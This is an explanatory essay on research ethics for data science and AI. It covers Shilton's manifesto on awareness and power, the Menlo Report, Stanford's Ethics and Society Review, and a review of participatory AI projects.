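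Hallinan and colleagues' study of comments on the Facebook experiment is a good example of research on broadcasts. The commenters knew that strangers would read their comments, but probably didn't expect researchers to study them. Hallinan and colleagues did not ask for their consent. They reasoned that people who comment on the news want others to know their views, and they quoted comments without names, choosing ones that a simple web search would not easily find. They also didn't want to rely on volunteers, because they wanted to hear from people who refuse to take part in research. Allowing commenters to opt out could have removed many of the harshest critics from the study.

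That study does little for awareness but does well on power, the other half of the proposal. Shilton's slides, *Excavating Awareness and Power for Trustworthy Data Science* (2023), list questions for researchers, including whether a study reveals personal information out of context, whether anyone could identify individuals or vulnerable groups, and whether the study helps a less vulnerable population at the expense of a more vulnerable one. The quoted comments revealed nothing sensitive and appeared in a discussion of the same subject. If someone had used them to predict the writers' sexuality, as the Stanford researchers did with faces, the answers would be much worse.

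A hypothetical study might buy phone location records to see how far people travel for medical care. This would be espionage in the manifesto's sense, and the researcher would have no obvious way to contact anyone in the data. The study also does poorly on the questions about power. Removing names would do little to protect people, because the address where a phone spends every night is likely the owner's home. The records could also reveal visits to a particular clinic. Shilton and colleagues ask researchers to consider what governments might do with their data, since states increasingly buy or subpoena such records. They are particularly concerned about immigration enforcement and criminal justice.

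The researcher could instead recruit volunteers to share their location, and accept a smaller sample. Or the supplier could add up journeys by district before handing over the data, which would reduce the danger without making anyone more aware. If neither is possible, the questions give the researcher reason to abandon the study. But the manifesto sets no threshold for when a researcher has to stop, so two careful people could reach different decisions.

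### Who counts as powerful?

Shilton and colleagues also argue that researchers can ethically study the very powerful without doing as much to inform or involve them. Their examples are legislators, technology companies and the architects of the financial system, whom the public has an interest in holding to account. They make a similar argument about people who perpetrate violence, hatred and bigotry. Extremist groups have threatened and harassed researchers, so asking these groups for permission could be dangerous.

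The clear cases are convincing. A legislator shouldn't be able to veto a study of legislators' public statements, and researchers shouldn't have to introduce themselves to a violent group before reading its posts. Harder cases include a town councillor, a teenager with a million followers or an unemployed man who shares racist jokes. Under the manifesto, the researcher decides whether such people are powerful or dangerous enough to lose some protection, even though the researcher may dislike them and benefits from not having to ask their permission.

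Shilton and her co-authors recognise that judging power is difficult, particularly for people who haven't studied theories of it. They say researchers need a clear theory of power and recommend work on feminism, anti-racism, anti-colonialism and queer theory adapted to digital data. These approaches can help researchers notice disadvantages they would otherwise miss, but are less helpful when the researcher has a stake in the answer. It would be sensible to involve a review board or another outsider in those cases, because a claim that someone deserves less protection needs an independent check more than most claims do.

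Powerful people's posts also include other people. A report on high-profile figures, described in Tech Policy Press, distinguishes bystanders in a crowd or background from people whom a post features, and discusses different norms for each. A politician may have little claim to privacy in a campaign video, but researchers still have to consider what they owe a child standing next to the politician.

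Platforms are powerful too, and researchers often depend on them for data. In the manifesto, Shilton and her coauthors ask researchers who work with companies to disclose the relationship and how it limits what the data can show. The reaction to the Facebook experiment is a good argument for this, since much of the public's anger was about Facebook itself.

### From manifesto to questionnaire

PERVADE turned these ideas into an online questionnaire, the Data Ethics Decision Support Tool. PERVADE's *The Data Ethics Tool is now live!* describes it as a tool for academic data scientists, including people who develop AI or work on digital health, sensors, social media or text. The team says its main finding about whether a use of data is ethical is "it depends", and it built the tool to walk researchers through what it depends on.

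In Shilton's slides, researchers start with a project's goals and whose interests it represents, then consider power, the four types of trace, and the norms of the place where the data came from. Later topics include security, how long to keep data, distressing inferences, harm to people outside the study, and how to balance open science against privacy. A review board may never consider several of these, especially harm to outsiders.

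After each answer, the researcher gets advice or a link to a resource. At the end, they can get a report by email with further recommendations and what PERVADE calls a "data ethics diagnostic score". The advice is probably more useful than the score. A single number is hard to reconcile with "it depends", and people may be tempted to look for answers that raise it. A study could do well on storage, consent and sharing and still have an indefensible purpose.

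The team released the tool in beta and said it would refine it using feedback, some of it from data science conferences. It also promised not to use people's answers for research. That should encourage honesty, but it means that ordinary use of the tool won't show whether it changes anyone's plans. PERVADE's list of publications for 2019 to 2023 includes no evaluation of the tool. A fair test would compare study designs from before and after researchers used it, ideally with a control group, and ask independent reviewers to judge them. Shilton has experience with this kind of work, including a 2020 paper on the same list about designing and evaluating a role-playing exercise on privacy.

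### Reflection without enforcement

Nobody has to use the tool, and no regulation requires researchers to think about awareness or power. Shilton and her coauthors acknowledge this in the manifesto, and add that review boards don't require it of ethnographers either. Ethnographers instead hold each other to it, partly by expecting authors to discuss their own position and influence in their writing.

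Shilton and colleagues want data science to develop similar habits. Senior researchers would teach students to reflect on awareness and power, journal and conference reviewers would look for that reflection in methods sections, and professional bodies would write it into their codes. They admit that codes are not enough on their own, but value them for spreading good practice, settling disputes and preserving what a field has learned from its scandals.

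Reviewers can at least reject a paper, but they mostly see what its author chose to write. An author can easily add a paragraph about power after collecting the data, and a reviewer may struggle to tell whether thinking about power influenced the research. Professional bodies can oppose a whole kind of work, however thoughtfully any one researcher has reflected on it. The American Anthropological Association, for example, opposed the Human Terrain System, a US Army programme that embedded social scientists with troops, as contrary to its code of ethics. But a professional body has little influence over people who never join it, and a company that keeps its research private doesn't have to satisfy journal reviewers.

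Stronger enforcement would probably have to come from law. An early National Law Review account of PERVADE suggested that a consensus code of ethics might eventually prompt legal and regulatory activity, as had happened with the Common Rule.

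## Rules made by research communities, and public participation in AI, 2023–2026

Computer security researchers had already tried much of what the manifesto asks of data scientists. Between 2009 and 2012, a group of them wrote the Menlo Report, ethical guidance for their field, with help from lawyers and the US Department of Homeland Security. Finn and Shilton (2023) recount this history in *Ethics governance development*. The guidance never became a regulation, but several of the field's main conferences came to require authors to discuss ethics.

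### Who wrote the Menlo Report, and why

DHS ran a programme called PREDICT, which gave researchers access to real records of internet traffic to study attacks. Sharing such data raised ethical questions, so the organisers added ethics workshops to the programme's regular meetings. One participant remembered about 50 people at the first few workshops, 40 of them computer scientists. The report lists 15 contributors, most of them volunteers, including six computer scientists, four lawyers or legal scholars and two DHS employees.

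They had several recent controversies in mind. In 2007 one team showed that it could de-anonymise network data shared by another team, which published a rebuke. Others had taken over networks of hijacked computers to study spam, or recorded traffic on Tor, a network people use to stay anonymous. Legal scholars warned that some of this monitoring might break wiretapping law. Conference reviewers saw papers that were technically good but made them uneasy, and had no guidelines for judging them. If such a paper was published, younger researchers could cite it as a precedent.

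Some review boards dismissed security projects as outside their remit, and one contributor said others had approved work that might have been illegal. The DHS official in charge wanted more consistent review of the projects he funded. Some contributors also hoped that sensible self-regulation would prevent outside regulation.

### Adapting Belmont to network traffic

The group adopted the Belmont Report's three principles and deliberately did not explore alternatives. It first had to decide whether network traffic counts as data about people, and it classed much network data as human subjects data. This implicitly gave review boards a larger role in security research. One contributor rejected the objection that security researchers only work with bytes, arguing that a medical researcher could equally claim to work only with blood samples. The group also extended respect for persons to computer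 systems and data that affect people outside the study.

The group then added a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, as a compromise with contributors who thought existing law already protected network data well enough. The principle offers no guidance for when law and public interest conflict, such as when exposing a dangerous flaw requires breaking a law. A companion document from 2013 applies the principles to 20 controversial cases.

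Finn and Shilton contacted all 15 contributors and interviewed 11 of them in 2018, then compared the interviews with the report, its companion and the contributors' other publications. The interviews are good evidence of why the group wrote what it did. They are weaker evidence of whether the report changed other people's research, because the contributors were looking back at least six years and judging their own influence.

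### Ethics work and what it leaves unsettled

Finn and Shilton use "ethics work" to mean the everyday effort of figuring out what is acceptable when no rule clearly applies. A reviewer who worries about a technically sound paper is doing ethics work, and so is a lab arguing over which data to keep. They draw on Malte Ziewitz, who studied how people in search engine optimisation cope with moral ambiguity in their jobs. They use "governance" to mean steering a whole field, partly by excluding research that ignores its norms.

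The Menlo group used what was available: an existing grant programme, principles from medicine, and review boards set up for other purposes. Finn and Shilton call this bricolage. It made the project feasible for a group of volunteers, but the borrowed parts did not always fit. The Belmont Report is mostly about harm to individual subjects, but a paper explaining how malicious software works may help criminals attack people who were never in the study. One contributor pointed out that criminals, unlike cancer, read published research and change their behaviour in response.

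The group also left open who should write such rules. No social scientists, members of the public or researchers behind the controversial studies took part. Ethicists were largely absent, although the organisers had tried to recruit some. Contributors talked about checking whether review boards applied the guidance, but never did. Finn and Shilton conclude that writing the rules created new ethics work, because researchers had to move from asking whether their data involved people to asking what they owed those people.

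### Did the guidance change research?

DHS published the Menlo Report for comment in December 2011, received 16 responses and never finished turning it into a regulation. By 2017, six security and network measurement conferences had introduced ethics requirements, but the first two did so in 2009 and 2011, before the final report came out. Two Menlo contributors sat on the committee of the 2009 conference, so the people involved may have mattered as much as the document. Finn and Shilton accept that the report's direct influence is hard to determine.

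Shilton drew a similar lesson in an interview with Robinson (2023), in *Navigating Controversy in Computing Research*. She said the contributors had been gloomy in 2018 but were more hopeful when she and Finn contacted them again before publication, because more conferences now required ethics statements and cited Menlo. She advises current efforts to involve respected technical researchers, who will later serve on conference committees, and to do better than Menlo at recruiting ethicists and social scientists. She expects progress to be slow. AI already has many statements of principles, and she cites a count of 84 sets of guidelines for AI alone. As in the manifesto, she puts her hopes in conference committees and the training of students. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) makes a related argument for building infrastructure to support ethics work rather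 than more tools.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether the volunteer developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, would notice security flaws in proposed changes to the code. They did not ask for the developers' consent. The university's review board decided that the study had no human subjects, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had introduced an ethics requirement in 2017, accepted the paper. Linux developers were furious, and the researchers withdrew the paper. Shilton, Finn and DuPont (2021), in *Shaping Ethical Computing Cultures*, suggest that following the Menlo Report might have helped the board see the people at the centre of the research. That may be true, but the study had passed both a review board and a conference's ethics requirement, the two checks that the report relied on.

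The three authors don't expect guidelines and conference rules to be enough. They also recommend advocacy, and their example is Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which began as a mailing list in 1981 and campaigned against computerised nuclear weapons. Its members risked jobs and grants by speaking out.

More recent evidence suggests that ethics statements have become common but not very thoughtful. In *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers. Papers that discussed ethics concentrated on board approval, protecting human subjects and telling companies about flaws responsibly, and rarely weighed harms against benefits. The interviewees strongly wanted research to be ethical, but were inconsistent in the values they considered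 and the decisions they reached.

This suggests that review boards may not prompt researchers to think about ethics. An author can report that a board approved the study, or found that it needed no approval, without discussing who might be harmed. Sri Ramulu and colleagues also note that researchers whose work falls outside human subjects rules may get no help in thinking about ethics. They cite earlier work in which professional codes of ethics made no significant difference to people's decisions, which gives reason to doubt the manifesto's optimism about codes. DHS has since archived the Menlo Report without replacing it.

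### Stanford's alternative: no review, no money

Because conference review comes late in a project, Stanford University introduced a review when researchers apply for funding. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of this Ethics and Society Review, which they set up with a large AI institute at the university. The institute does not release a grant until the researchers complete the review.

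Applicants write a statement, usually about a page long, on the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also say what researchers in their field should do about those risks and how their own project's design does this. The organisers added this second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

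The institute first chooses, on merit, the proposals it wants to fund. At least two academics then read each proposal, including one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. The panel can clear a project or ask for changes, sometimes over several rounds. As a last resort it can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

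In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every proposal. Researchers on one large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether software rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present and to consulting experts on educational equity.

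The panel secured a weaker commitment from a team building sensors to detect stress at work, which employers could use to monitor staff. After some discussion, the team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper. That may influence other engineers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from buying a version without the protections.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the small projects' lead researchers and got answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who answered, 58% said Stanford's Ethics and Society Review had influenced their design (95% confidence interval, 37% to 77%). All of them were willing to go through it again, although 37% of those whom the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if required. Bernstein told Stanford University that he had expected complaints about red tape.

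The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four named something concrete they had changed, including one who had rethought the project's main research question. Six more said it was too early to tell but expected an effect. The team did not measure researchers' views beforehand, and a few researchers had applied partly because of the review, so some of the apparent benefit may come from people who already cared about ethics.

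The panel's comments are better evidence because they don't depend on researchers' opinions of the process. Panellists raised risks that the applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 small projects. None of the 35 statements discussed using public data from people who did not know about the research, an issue especially relevant to Shilton's work. Panellists raised it only twice, although the review was designed to look beyond the Common Rule.

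Later information about the review comes mainly from the people who run it. Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) presents lessons from five years' experience. That experience shows the process can last, but it does not independently test whether the research became less harmful.

The Stanford review comes close to Shilton's earlier idea of boards as design advisers, though its organisers found that panellists slipped into judging proposals rather than coaching applicants. It also fills a gap in federal review by covering harm to groups. Its instructions give LGBTQ people as an example of a group at risk, and a federal board could set aside that risk in the Stanford face study. But a team with other funding would not have to write the statement. The panel also has no community members, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation.

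### Who takes part in participatory AI?

Shilton's recent work concerns people outside the university. At TRAILS, she leads research on participatory design, which TRAILS describes as creating and using AI in line with the values of diverse groups, especially groups that developers have previously left out. In UMIACS's *What Is Participatory Design in AI?* (2026), she applies the manifesto's distinction between trust and trustworthiness to AI and says participation is important for making AI systems trustworthy.

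The article describes a worldwide review by Shilton's team that matches *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, a paper by Magana Arango and Shilton. They searched Google, Google Scholar and YouTube in English and Spanish and collected 95 projects that involved people beyond the core research team. They looked for variety and stopped when new searches no longer added any, so their percentages describe these projects and not participatory AI as a whole. About half the projects came from North America and Europe.

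Governments, charities, universities and companies involved the public in AI in different ways. Canada's government used working groups, public comments, and meetings with businesses, activists and citizens to develop its AI policy, while Colombia's relied on public comments and small groups of experts. Charities and grassroots groups more often aimed to shift power towards the people affected. Universities tended to work with a system's users, such as blind people testing an app that recognises objects. In many projects, companies treated participation as a way to solve technical problems.

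Workshops and interviews were the most common methods, but participants also did work specific to AI:

| Project | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Masakhane | Helped build machine translation for languages with few digital resources |
| WeBuildAI | Scored what a food-donation algorithm should prioritise, then chose the model closest to their views |
| SynthBio (Google) | Edited text that a language model had drafted, to make a dataset |
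| 2023 exercise at the Defcon security conference | Tried to make large language models produce errors |
| Wikipedia's ORES | Worked with engineers to adapt moderation software, then audited it in use |

Magana Arango and Shilton found a gap in participatory work on how people interact with language models, including how they write prompts. They also explain how each task could make a system more trustworthy. For example, people who help choose the training data may notice that it leaves out their community. But the researchers did not measure whether any of the 95 systems turned out better, and they call the link between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven". People who take part may come to trust a system, but that trust may not spread to the much larger public that does not.

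### Participation as accountability

In 2020, Mona Sloane and three co-authors published *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, the best-known objection to relying on public participation in AI. One co-author, Emanuel Moss, later worked on Shilton's manifesto. Magana Arango and Shilton cite the paper's warning that an institution can use participation to make itself look ethical. A company may also consult only its users, to improve a product, and ignore everyone else the product affects. Magana Arango and Shilton accept much of this and agree that participation alone cannot prevent AI's harms.

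Sherry Arnstein raised this worry in 1969. She ranked forms of public involvement on a ladder from no real participation up to citizen control, and argued that participation without a transfer of power preserves the status quo. *Power to the People?* (2022), by Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, quotes a French poster from 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate" but ends with "they profit" instead of "they participate".

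Consultation holds developers to account only if the people affected can find out what happened to their advice, and someone can change or stop the system if its developers ignored it. SynthBio did not meet these conditions, because editing the dataset gave workers no say over its purpose. The Defcon participants could expose errors but had to rely on companies to fix them. WeBuildAI's participants had real influence over the algorithm's priorities. Wikipedia's editors come closest of the four to meeting the conditions, because they keep checking the software after its release.

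The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit may be the most promising example in the review. Researchers designed it with civil rights groups to help advocates question automated systems and take positions on policy. Advocates can use it without a developer's invitation, which makes it much harder for the developer to involve them only for show.

Sloane and her co-authors are right that participation is no fix, but some forms of it help with accountability. It is hard to say how common those forms are, because Magana Arango and Shilton sorted projects by region, organiser, outlook and method, but not by how much power participants had. They do ask future projects to report this. In industry, even consultation seems rare. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes Groves and colleagues' interviews with AI practitioners, who knew the recommended practices but seldom saw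 the public take part at their own workplaces.

Public bodies can also lose interest. Colombia's AI policy website disappeared after a change of government, along with the record of that participation.

### "No AI Without Us"

Shilton gave a keynote, "No AI Without Us", at a University of Delaware Data Science Institute symposium on 24 October 2025. According to UDaily's *Making artificial intelligence trustworthy and ethical*, the university's own report, she criticised an era of "hurry up and adopt" and argued that building AI with the people it affects is worth it, though slower and sometimes uncomfortable. She acknowledged the main weakness of this approach, which is that researchers did not yet know how to build trust at scale.

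In the panel discussion afterwards, she said that many students learn ethics from the start and then meet a boss who says, "No. Build it." This is a serious problem for her hopes about education, because a graduate who can spot a harm still needs the authority to act on it, or at least some protection for objecting.

Shilton said that universities still have to work out how AI "challenges fundamental science" and do not have to adopt it quickly. This was the closest she came to discussing the use of generative AI in research, and she did not propose rules for researchers who use it. UDaily reports no view from her on catastrophic risks from AI.

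Local governments already answer to the public, and Shilton's newest project studies how those in Maryland and Washington, D.C. put broad AI principles into practice. Ventsias (2026) reported in August that TRAILS had funded the work, which she is doing with Jwan Khisro and Joseph Dunne. The three will examine how officials define trustworthy AI, involve the public in decisions and handle accountability problems, and they plan to write guidance for other cities and counties. It would be most useful if they recorded how often residents' objections led an official to change a system or decide not to use it.
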